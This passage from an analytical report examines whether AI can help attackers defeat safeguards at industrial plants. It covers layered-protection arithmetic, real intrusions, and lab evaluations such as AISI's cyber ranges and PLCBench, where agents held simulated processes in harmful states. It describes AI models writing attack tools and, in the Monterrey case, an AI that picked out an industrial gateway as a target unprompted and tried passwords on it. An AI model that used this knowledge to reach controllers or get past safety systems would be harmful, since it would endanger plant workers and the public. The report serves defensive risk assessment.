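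Exposed systems often have weak authentication too. NSA, CISA and other agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were getting into controllers that had no password or still used the factory default. Strong passwords help less once attackers have stolen them. At Petro Rabigh, the intruders used stolen administrator passwords and kept getting in even after the security team changed passwords and added a second login step.

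Suppliers' access is harder for the owner to judge. A company that maintains pumps or controllers remotely needs a connection, and it may have installed one that the plant's staff do not know about. The agencies warn that owners who depend on outside firms may not realise their systems are exposed. The supplier may also not know that anyone is attacking such connections. A plant can therefore pass its own firewall inspection and still have an open route to its controllers.

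The remaining weaknesses determine how far an intrusion can spread. If a safety system shares a network or an engineering workstation with the ordinary control system, an intruder may be able to compromise both on the same day. Sharing saves money, and those savings are easier to budget for than a possible attack.

Incomplete safety requirements leave some dangers without any safeguard, as happened with the rotor speeds at Natanz. The usual methods of listing hazards were developed for physical and operational risks, and Idaho National Laboratory, in a later report on hazard analysis, finds that they are often inadequate for cyber threats. For example, a team may rightly conclude that two valves will never stick open together by chance and leave that combination out of the requirements, but one person with access to both valves can open them with two commands. Better hazard analysis can find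 some of these gaps before an attacker does.

Poor control of temporary overrides is perhaps the easiest weakness to fix, since it mostly takes a list of overrides, a deadline for each and someone to check the keys in person. But turning a controller's key back to normal locks in whatever program is there, including a malicious one, so the July update to the 2026 advisory tells owners to check the program first.

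AI components can add weaknesses of their own, such as corrupted data, but they still use the same networks and passwords as the rest of the system.

### The vessel with an intruder

The heated vessel bursts about once in a million years if only the steam control fails at random. Suppose that an intrusion also happens once a century, and that it disables the controller, the alarm and the safety system together and lets in too much steam. Only the relief valve remains:

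0.01 per year (intrusion) × 1 (alarm) × 1 (safety system) × 0.01 (relief valve) = 0.0001 per year

The vessel now bursts once in 10,000 years, a hundred times as often as from random faults, although nobody has changed a single component. If the safety system is out of the intruder's reach, it keeps its ordinary PFD:

0.01 per year (intrusion) × 1 (alarm) × 0.01 (safety system) × 0.01 (relief valve) = 0.000001 per year

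That is once in a million years, about the same as the risk from random faults. Together, the two risks come to once in 500,000 years.

"Once a century" is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. Nobody has measured how often a particular plant suffers this kind of intrusion, and reasonable guesses could differ by a factor of a thousand.

| An intrusion happens | Vessel bursts, safety system within reach | Vessel bursts, safety system out of reach |
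|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| Once in 100 years | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 1 million years |
| Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 10 million years |
| Once in 10,000 years | Once in 1 million years | Once in 100 million years |

In every row, putting the safety system out of an intruder's reach makes a burst caused by an intruder a hundred times less likely. An engineer can therefore use the comparison to choose between two designs without knowing which row is correct. The last row shows that when the safety system is within reach, even an intrusion once in 10,000 years adds as much risk as all the random failures of the steam control. Engineers can justify ignoring intruders in that design only if they believe intrusions are rarer than that.

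The relief valve's factor of 0.01 assumes that engineers chose a valve large enough for the most steam the plant can deliver. If they sized it for a milder fault, a deliberate overload could exceed what it can vent. Its factor would then become 1, and the vessel would burst once a century. A vessel strong enough to withstand the highest possible steam pressure avoids this problem. Frederickson puts the chance that such a vessel fails at one in ten thousand, so the rate is 0.01 × 0.0001 per year, or once in a million years, even if every other safeguard fails, including the relief valve.

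### Why failure rates do not carry over to an attacker

The calculation replaces the PFD of each layer the intruder can reach with 1. A PFD is the probability that the safety system happens to have a hidden fault when the pressure rises too far, and the vessel is in danger only when both occur together. An attacker can make them occur together by disabling the safety system and then raising the pressure. A worse but still moderate PFD, such as 0.1, would be appropriate only if the two coincided by chance.

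A safeguard's average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is misleading when an attacker can choose when to act, even if the attacker cannot tamper with the safeguard. If the safeguard is tested yearly, a PFD that averages 0.01 is near zero just after each test and rises to about 0.02 just before the next. During an authorised override, it is 1. The average is suitable for hazards that arise at random times, but an attacker can wait until the PFD is high.

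Unlike rust and other physical causes of failure, attackers also learn. The FBI says that after the August shutdown exposed Triton, the intruders went back into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

Hardware faults in different plants are mostly unrelated, so engineers can pool the records of thousands of valves into one failure rate. But a weakness in a controller's design is present in every plant that uses that controller. The Triton malware was tailored to one controller model running one version of its internal software, so it could not simply spread everywhere, but the FBI warns that someone could design a similar attack against other makes. Ten years without an incident at a thousand plants, which would be excellent evidence that a valve is reliable, would therefore be rather weak evidence that the plants could withstand an attack nobody had tried before.

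Deliberate intrusions seem to belong with the systematic failures that IEC 61511 treats as statistically unpredictable. Some researchers still want to include them in risk calculations. Lamar University's *Rethinking Industrial Resiliency* describes a study that adds cybersecurity to layer of protection analysis, using a centrifuge in a polyethylene plant as its example. The study finds a structural gap in the traditional method. Adding cybersecurity is worthwhile because the team has to write down which layers one intrusion could disable. The starting frequency will still be a judgement, and it can change quickly if attackers get better tools.

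### The argument in four premises

AI could be such a tool. The case that malicious AI can bypass the safeguards of a critical operation rests on four premises:

1. AI can help an attacker reach control equipment.
2. AI can turn that access into a lasting dangerous condition.
3. AI can defeat the safeguards that do not depend on that equipment.
4. AI can do this before anyone finds the weakness or the intrusion.

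People have already met most of these conditions without AI, though rarely all at the same plant. An earlier version of Stuxnet reached the equipment, was able to raise the pressure, defeated the protection system and stayed hidden for years. The attackers behind Triton reached the safety system, but the plant discovered them before they had created any danger. It is still unclear how much AI adds, for instance by letting less skilled people attempt such attacks or by making the attacks quick enough to repeat at many plants.

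The first and second premises are easy to confuse. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on real controllers, distinguishes between reaching a controller, changing a value in it, and keeping a physical process in a harmful state. A controller may accept a change that does not affect the process, or its program may overwrite the change a moment later. Causing lasting harm requires knowledge of the particular plant. Stuxnet's developers knew Natanz in extraordinary detail, yet changes that Iran later made to the layout would have made the pressure attack useless. Langner nevertheless argues that imitators would not need the resources of a state. His view becomes much more plausible if AI can work out how an unfamiliar plant operates from its documents and sensor readings.

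Much of the disagreement about the danger is about the third premise, and whether it holds varies from plant to plant. On the heated vessel, the attacker would have to get past a safety system on its own network and then a relief valve with no electronics. In the American attacks of 2026, the shutdown and alarm logic was in the same controllers that the intruders reprogrammed. Where a plant has no other safeguards, the third premise holds automatically, and the first two are enough to put people in danger. It also holds wherever the attacker finds a danger that no safeguard covers.

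The fourth premise is about time, and AI may help both attackers and defenders. An attacker who works faster leaves defenders less time to react, but defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first. Defenders can also benefit from attackers' mistakes, as when bugs in the Triton malware exposed its operators. An AI agent that tries many things quickly might be easier to detect than a patient human, but it might also write software with fewer bugs.

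The premises also apply, with small changes, to an agent that nobody told to attack. The agent takes the attacker's place, and the third premise becomes that the agent would get past an independent safeguard between it and its task. If a plant has installed the AI in its own control system, the first premise is true because the plant has already connected it.

Multiplying separate probability guesses for the four premises would repeat the mistake of multiplying failure probabilities for layers that are not independent. Four guesses of 0.5 multiply to about 0.06. That is likely too low, because an attacker whose AI can keep an unfamiliar plant in a dangerous state is probably also better than average at getting past the next safeguard.

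## What AI has done in real attacks

Real attacks are most useful for testing the first premise, that AI can help an attacker reach control equipment. The best-documented case is an intrusion at a Mexican water utility, where investigators recovered the attacker's files and could see what the AI models had done. US agencies have also warned about AI-written scripts aimed at controllers and about automated attacks on office networks. In the attacks that stopped or broke machinery, AI is not known to have helped cause the damage.

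### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker using two commercial AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, broke into several Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help with one victim, the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of the recovered items, most of them attack scripts written by AI.

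Claude did most of the technical work, including planning the intrusion, writing the tools and rewriting them when they failed. GPT processed the stolen data and produced reports in Spanish. The main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, built on techniques that were already public. Another program, for controlling compromised machines, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos estimates that the models did in hours what would traditionally have taken days or weeks.

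The attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found an industrial gateway, a server that passes data between the plant and the office. The gateway had a web page for monitoring and controlling equipment. Within hours of the attacker's entry, Claude had identified the server and rated it a valuable target because it might lead to the plant. Nobody had told Claude to look for industrial systems, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about them.

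Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker later entered the plant's network, so as far as anyone knows, the attacker never reached a controller.

A person seems to have decided to attack the gateway. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, the attacker was looking for data to steal until the gateway turned up, and then told the model to attack it. Without the model, though, the attacker might well have overlooked the gateway.

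The Monterrey attack supports only part of the first premise. The model found a possible way into the plant and explained why it mattered, but couldn't get through. The page was reachable from the office network and protected by a single password, so a stolen password would probably have been enough. The attack also used models available last winter, and their successors are considerably more capable.

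### The warning about Siemens controllers

In an August 2026 advisory, five agencies, including NSA and CISA, reported that attackers were using AI to write scripts for Siemens controllers from public information about them. The attackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory, settings and program, and the attackers had both read data in controllers and written data to them. Their main American targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

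The agencies think the activity was likely reconnaissance and preparation, with the attackers testing their methods on particular models and learning how the targets worked so that they could cause disruption later.

Attempts to write to industrial equipment are more worrying than attempts to read from it, which happen all the time. Cato Networks, a network company, counted more than 235,000 automated read requests to 14,426 internet addresses in the autumn of 2025, according to Help Net Security. All the write attempts Cato saw came from one machine. But a write can be a harmless test, and the agencies do not report that any of the writes in their advisory disturbed a process.

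The agencies warn in the advisory that an intruder could injure people by manipulating emergency shutdown systems or safety interlocks, which stop equipment from operating in a dangerous state. They list this as a possible consequence and don't say that anyone has seen it happen. The controller models under attack include some built for safety functions. That may mean the attackers are interested in safeguards, or only that they are targeting every version of a common product.

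The agencies also say that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to build working attack tools. They publish no measurement of this, and they don't name the attackers, count the affected sites or explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They may have evidence that they can't release, but outsiders have to take these claims largely on trust.

The advisory is stronger evidence for the first premise than Monterrey in one way, because the AI-written scripts were working on controllers. But it is weaker in another, because the controllers at risk were open to the internet or poorly separated from other networks, and people were getting into similar controllers that same year without any reported help from AI.

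### ARTEX and the FBI's notice

Most of the AI-assisted attacks that American agencies have reported since the autumn targeted offices. In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice of 5 December, the FBI warned of campaigns against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. The notice uses "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that a presidential order directs the agency to use the term.

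The FBI's main example is ARTEX, a free program that lets a language model carry out an intrusion. Its stated purpose was penetration testing, in which a system's owner authorises a break-in to find weaknesses. Criminals and state-linked groups adopted it within weeks of its release in the summer of 2026. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies were already circulating. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a search that found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

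An earlier FBI alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The attacks hit sectors including energy, manufacturing and health care.

The success rate can be low. In one October campaign that the security company CrowdStrike tied to ARTEX, a China-based group targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine, fewer than one in twenty. That may still be enough for the attackers, because each attempt takes so few resources.

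People still direct these attacks. The Hacker News reports that in the campaigns documented so far, people chose the targets and oversaw the attacks. The FBI calls the attacks "largely automated", and an agent chooses its own next step after reading the results of the last one. A plant's defenders therefore still face a person with a motive, but that person can now pursue many plants at once.

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that the agency has responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations. An agent did not necessarily get into a plant in any of these incidents, since a power company also has email, payroll and a customer website. The signs of attack that the FBI lists concern web logins, cloud accounts and email, and the chain of events it describes ends with data theft. However,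 the intruders at Petro Rabigh also started in the office network, so getting into that network faster shortens the first stage of an attack on a plant.

### Damage with no known help from AI

On 29 December 2025, during snow and low temperatures, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, describes the attacks as purely destructive. The attackers ruined controllers at the substations that connect the farms to the grid, and the grid companies lost remote control, but the farms kept generating electricity. Security software blocked an attempt to wipe the heating plant's computers.

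In two cases, the attackers also disabled protection relays, which are safeguards that detect and isolate electrical faults. The attackers got in with a default password, and CERT Polska's reconstruction of the events at the substations includes no use of AI.

The damage at the substations looks like the work of a simple script. The script went through the devices in numerical order, and when it failed on one, it did not continue to the next devices on that part of the network. An AI agent would probably have tried something else, since the FBI lists rapid changes to failed requests as one sign of an AI agent. The attackers may have used a model to help write some of their software, but they didn't need that help to cause this damage.

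Attackers hit a second heating plant, which serves 50,000 residents, in the same month. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) first made the attack public in August 2026. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. Operators reacted quickly, the outage was short, and nobody lost heating. The attackers got in through a private mobile network whose settings let any device on it communicate with any other. CERT Polska found that other Polish organisations commonly use the same settings.

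CERT Polska points to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service as the attacker, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

The campaign in the United States, in which intruders linked to Iran disabled shutdown and alarm logic, also took little skill to start. According to Help Net Security, the intruders ran the manufacturer's own configuration software on rented computers, and the exposed controllers accepted the connection. They also changed the figures on some operators' screens. The FBI, CISA and other agencies published an advisory on the campaign in April 2026 and updated it on 22 July.

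A few days after that update, on 26 and 27 July, attackers disrupted more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. In the town of Braham, an operator found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that the town kept its supply because of its water tower. A full water tower, like the relief valve on the heated vessel, works without a computer.

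The Minnesota attackers seem to have used crude methods. Avertium, a security company, says they changed the network addresses and passwords of exposed controllers, and that utilities lost control of equipment, lost water pressure and had flooding. At least seven states had reported such incidents by 30 July, according to The Hacker News (2026). American officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that intelligence agencies thought Iran was likely responsible, but the government had not officially confirmed this by 4 August.

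The most expensive damage to machinery may have been at an Israeli food producer. An intruder changed valve settings in the refrigeration system, and liquid refrigerant flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Profero, the company that handled the response, blames a group it says the Iranian state directs.

| Attack | Known role of AI | Furthest point reached | Physical effect |
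|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey, January 2026 | Did most of the technical work | Login page of the industrial gateway | None |
| Siemens controllers, 2026 | Wrote attack scripts | Data inside controllers | None reported |
| ARTEX campaigns, 2026 | Carried out many of the steps | Office and cloud systems | None reported |
| Poland, December 2025 | None known in the damage to equipment | Controllers and protection relays | Turbine stopped, remote control of wind and solar farms lost |
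| Iran-linked campaign in the US, 2026 | None reported | Shutdown and alarm logic | Lost production |
| Minnesota, July 2026 | None reported | Controllers | Pump stopped, pressure lost, flooding |
| Israeli food producer, 2026 | None reported | Refrigeration controls | Compressors destroyed |

None of these seven cases involved both AI and physical damage. That could be partly luck, because there are so few cases and AI use is so hard to detect afterwards.

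### How much AI adds

The American agencies think AI lets many more people attempt attacks that used to require specialists. Monterrey is good evidence for this, because an attacker with no visible knowledge of industrial systems had a model that could identify the right server and explain it. Attacks with physical effects are still rare. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites a count of 57 worldwide in 2025 by the security company Waterfall. If few people have had the skill to carry out such an attack, AI could raise that number considerably by letting many more people try, even if it is no better than the specialists.

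AI could also fix attacks that would otherwise fail because of bad code. Help Net Security describes a sabotage program aimed at Israeli water treatment that deleted itself because of a logic error. Its developers had also barely written the part meant to alter the treatment process. Language models are good at finding such errors and finishing incomplete code. A competent model might have caught the logic error, but the developers would still have needed to know what to change in the plant.

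Dragos is much more cautious about what attackers are doing now. It saw nothing in Monterrey that gave the attacker a new industrial capability. The techniques were public, and the attacker tried to get into the gateway by guessing passwords. SecurityWeek reports that Dragos also thinks AI carrying out industrial attacks independently is beyond what adversaries can currently do. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and would gain from more alarm, which makes its caution more believable. That interest is also a reason to be a little wary of its advice that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough without monitoring, especially as the attacker at Monterrey failed to guess the password.

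The security company Kaspersky reviewed roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026, and its researchers described many attempts to interfere with industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security concludes that attackers need to know the equipment to cause serious damage rather than a nuisance. Sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but to destroy the compressors, the intruder in Israel had to know how a refrigeration system fails.

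These views conflict less than they appear to, because an attack can become much more common without requiring anything new. CISA says the new tools use the same techniques against the same weaknesses, only faster and against more organisations. The remaining dispute is whether a model can also supply the knowledge of machinery.

One case seems too little to support Help Net Security's view that this began to happen in Monterrey, where the model explained an industrial system to someone who did not understand it. Recognising a gateway from its web page and manual takes far less knowledge than wrecking a particular pump without tripping its safeguards. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, worries that AI can absorb technical drawings and process manuals from public sources, so that anyone determined enough could learn how a process works. Kaspersky expects a similar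 risk as industrial firms put their own engineering problems to public models. Both are forecasts, and for now laboratory tests are better evidence than real attacks on whether a model can turn access into a physical effect.

The limit that Kaspersky's review points to also applies only to some attacks. Someone who wants to destroy a compressor has to understand compressors, but the attackers in Minnesota apparently stopped a pump by locking its owners out of the controls. Even if AI only made such crude attacks more common, it would still matter wherever a stoppage alone is dangerous. Braham had a water tower to fall back on, but a hospital that loses control of its equipment may have much less time.

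### Safety systems and unreported cases

No public case up to early December 2026 shows AI defeating a safety system. People carried out the known attacks on safeguards, including Triton, the altered shutdown logic in the United States and the attack on relays in Poland. The closest case is in the Siemens advisory, which reports AI-written scripts and lists safety controllers among the targets, but the agencies do not report that anyone disabled a safety controller.

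This absence proves less if many cases stay hidden, and there are good reasons to think that many do. The clearest example is the second Polish heating plant, where attackers stopped a turbine and the public did not hear about it for more than seven months. CISA gives no number for its "numerous" incidents and does not separate attempts from successful break-ins. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson declined even to say how many federal agencies were affected.

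AI's role in an attack is even harder to establish than the attack itself. A script on a victim's computer may look much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. At Monterrey, investigators had the attacker's own material, which is unusual. In Poland, the attackers reset the network devices they had entered through, and CERT Polska could not recover complete logs from any of them. Some of the attacks listed above with no reported AI role may therefore have involved AI.

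The absence of public cases in which AI defeated a safety system makes a large number of such attacks unlikely if disclosure is reasonably good, but it can't rule out a few. Nobody knows what proportion of these attacks would become public with AI's part in them established. Suppose it is one in five, and each case comes to light independently of the others. Three attacks would then all stay hidden about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and twenty would all stay hidden only about one time in a hundred. If the proportion were one in twenty, twenty attacks would all stay hidden more than a third of the time.

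Severe accidents are more likely than most events to become public, because an explosion or a town without water is hard to hide. Investigators can still miss the cause, as specialists did when they blamed a mechanical fault for the first shutdown at Petro Rabigh. An attacker who disabled a safety system and then waited would cause no accident to investigate.

Timing also limits the inference. At the large Polish heating plant, the first signs of an intruder date from March 2025, nine months before the attempt to wipe its computers, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was behind both. ARTEX has been available only since the summer of 2026. If someone used it in August 2026 to begin an intrusion that took as long, the damage might not come until the spring of 2027.

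## What AI agents have achieved in controlled tests

Researchers who build their own targets can record everything an agent does, repeat an attack many times and see where it fails, without relying on victims to report attacks. Most of their published tests concern the first two premises, that AI can help an attacker reach control equipment and that it can turn that access into a lasting dangerous condition. Few tests include a safeguard that is separate from the equipment under attack, so there is much less evidence on the third premise.

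### Cooling Tower

In the spring of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on two cyber ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model, announced in April, was the first to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It could not finish Cooling Tower. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. The Monterrey attack ended at a similar point, at the login page of a server between the office and the plant.

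AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. AISI points out that jumps this big don't always need a new model. An assessment of what a model can do may therefore go out of date even if the product's name hasn't changed.

With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The overall rate also doesn't show how hard the industrial part is, because runs that get stuck in the office part never reach it. If five of the ten runs got through the office part, for example, the model finished the industrial part in three of those five.

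Both ranges are easier to attack than a real plant. The agent starts inside the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alert has no consequences. But AISI also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and it expects models would do better with a higher limit.

### Zero Energy

AISI has since built harder ranges, and the hardest is Zero Energy. Despite its name, it simulates a company's office network, not a power plant. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a weak path for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

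Three OpenAI models attempted it, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra completed only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

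A model that succeeds in all 12 runs may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would get the same result about one time in twenty. But even 78 per cent would be a very high success rate against a network that its builders had tried to secure.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make a public model refuse to help with an attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. This makes it harder to predict how the model would do against another well-secured network. However, GPT-5.6 Sol did not get through even with the error's help, unless the error helped only the newer models.

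The absence of defenders probably matters more. An alert security team would have plenty of time to notice something during a 15-hour run, although many organisations have no such team.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports an average success rate of 100 per cent on challenges in finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion challenges, the two models scored 52 and 51 per cent. The newer model was better at breaking in but not noticeably better at avoiding detection. This is some evidence against the fourth premise, that AI can do its work before anyone finds the intrusion.

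Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. The two organisations probably mean different things by "hardened". AISI's network followed many best practices for cyber defence but had no defenders, so it might not have met Irregular's standard.

For a plant, Zero Energy is evidence about the first premise only. An agent that can take over a well-built office network can get as far as the intruders at Petro Rabigh had by May 2017, when they still had to find a way into the refinery's safety system. The low cost may matter as much as the success rate. At $168 each, attempts on 200 networks would cost about $34,000, a small sum for a criminal group, let alone a state. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh writes that the progress of the leading models "changes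 the risk calculus for all organisations".

### How fast the ability is growing

AISI measures growth by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It gives models a set of narrow security problems, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

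In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost five doublings, or about 23 months. Mythos Preview, announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, solved all six of the problems that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI did not know whether this was a single jump or the start of an even faster trend.

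These estimates are rough because experts timed themselves on only a little over a third of the problems, and six long problems provide little evidence about long tasks. Leaving out any one model changes the 4.7-month doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend doesn't depend on any single model. The research organisation METR found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because without a limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a task length.

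The more serious limit for critical operations is that the problems test skills such as taking software apart to find its flaws and breaking into websites. Someone can be excellent at both without knowing how a distillation column behaves. The trend is therefore good evidence that reaching the controller is getting easier, but weak evidence about what an agent can do once it gets there.

### From a controller to a dangerous process

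PLCBench, published in August 2026, tests the stage that follows the office attack. In this hardware-in-the-loop test, Zhou and colleagues connected real commercial controllers to simulated physical processes and let AI agents try to cause harm. Each agent could already reach a controller over the network. They told each agent what the process was and what harmful state to produce, but not how to communicate with the controller, which stored values mattered, or what program was running. Each agent had one hour and 100 actions.

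The researchers used four controllers and four processes. The first three processes involved controlling the level in a single tank, the temperature of a heated process, and both the level and the temperature of a mixing tank. The fourth had four linked tanks, where raising the level in one also affected others. Five models each attempted all 16 pairings of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

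A separate program scored each run from recordings of the network traffic, the controller and the simulated process, and ignored what the agent claimed to have done. Before testing, the researchers confirmed that every process stayed safe for an hour if nobody interfered and that the harmful state was reachable, so a failed run can't be explained by broken equipment or an impossible task. They counted a model's refusal as a failure, so a low score may reflect refusals as well as inability.

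| Point reached | Runs, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found how the controller communicates | 191 |
| Read data from the controller (usable access) | 142 |
| Changed any value in it | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process depends on | 137 |
| Held the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the process in the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

The 75 successes are 31.3 per cent of the runs. Almost no runs failed at the stages in the middle of the table. Of the 142 agents that could read from a controller, 137 went on to change something that mattered. In these laboratory controllers, which the researchers had deliberately left open to changes, an agent that could observe the process needed to do little more to interfere with it.

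### Where the runs failed

Agents failed most often before they had usable access, in 98 runs. Whether they gained access depended heavily on the controller. Agents read data in 118 of 120 runs on two of the four controllers, but in only 24 of 120 on the other two. Only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ever got into the harder pair.

A further test suggests that plants can't rely on unusual equipment for protection. When the researchers replaced the four controllers with a software version that communicated in one common way, all 60 agents changed a value that the process depended on, and half of them went on to sustain the harmful state. Zhou and colleagues call the difficulty of unfamiliar controllers "friction" and expect it to gradually disappear as agents improve. It also disappears once someone writes a tool that handles the unfamiliar part.

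Another 62 runs failed after the agent had changed a relevant value, because the process did not go where the agent wanted or did not stay there. The controller might close a valve that the agent had opened, for example, or drain the tank by another route. The harder the process was to steer, the more often the agents failed:

| Process | Runs with a relevant change | Runs that sustained the harmful state |
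|---|---|---|
| Level in one tank | 34 | 25 (74%) |
| Temperature | 36 | 20 (56%) |
| Level and temperature together | 34 | 19 (56%) |
| Four linked tanks | 33 | 11 (33%) |

This supports Help Net Security's view, based on the record of real attacks, that gaining access to a controller is much easier than causing a serious effect. It also shows that the difference in difficulty is fairly small for simple processes. Four linked tanks may be enough to defeat most of these agents, and a real refinery has thousands of interacting variables. However, an attacker doesn't have to target the most complicated part of a plant.

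The models differed enormously:

| Model | Successful runs, out of 48 | Pairings with at least one success, out of 16 | Pairings with three successes, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 (79%) | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 (31%) | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 (19%) | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 (17%) | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 (10%) | 3 | 0 |

GPT 5.5 accounted for more than half of the successes. It sustained the harmful state in 38 of the 40 runs where it had changed a relevant value, compared with 37 of 97 for the other four models combined. Unlike the other models, DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly failed after pushing the process into an abnormal state. It reached that point in 20 of the 23 runs where it had changed a relevant value, but held the full harmful state in only five.

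The average success rate of 31.3 per cent is a poor guide to the danger because it depends on which models the researchers included. An attacker would use the best model available and could try again after a failure. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts and at least once in each of the 16 pairings, which is closer to what a plant should plan for. GPT 5.5 is also no longer OpenAI's best model.

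### More data made the agents more dangerous

The researchers repeated 90 of the runs. The only change was that the agents could see more about the process, including intermediate measurements, the state of the control loop and summaries of recent behaviour. The researchers used only the two easier controllers and left out the single tank, so that nearly every run would reach the physical process.

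With the original information, 86 of the 90 agents changed a relevant value, and 38 of those (44.2 per cent) sustained the harmful state. With more information, 89 changed a relevant value, and 57 of those (64.0 per cent) sustained the harmful state. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large, although runs with the same model and controller are not independent. The extra data made little difference to whether agents could change a relevant value, but it helped them see the effects of their changes and correct them, as it would help an operator.

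Plants collect this kind of data in the historian and often copy it to the office for analysis. An intruder who can read the historian and also write to a controller has the same advantage the agents had in the second set of runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping detailed monitoring data available to legitimate staff through accounts that cannot change the process. Hiding the data from everyone would be worse, because operators need it to notice problems.

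### Dangers between the limits

Each simulated process had its own protection written into the controller's program. If a tank became extremely full or a temperature extremely high, the program overrode other commands and drained or cooled the process. The agents could not rewrite that program, but many still succeeded because the protection did not cover the harmful states.

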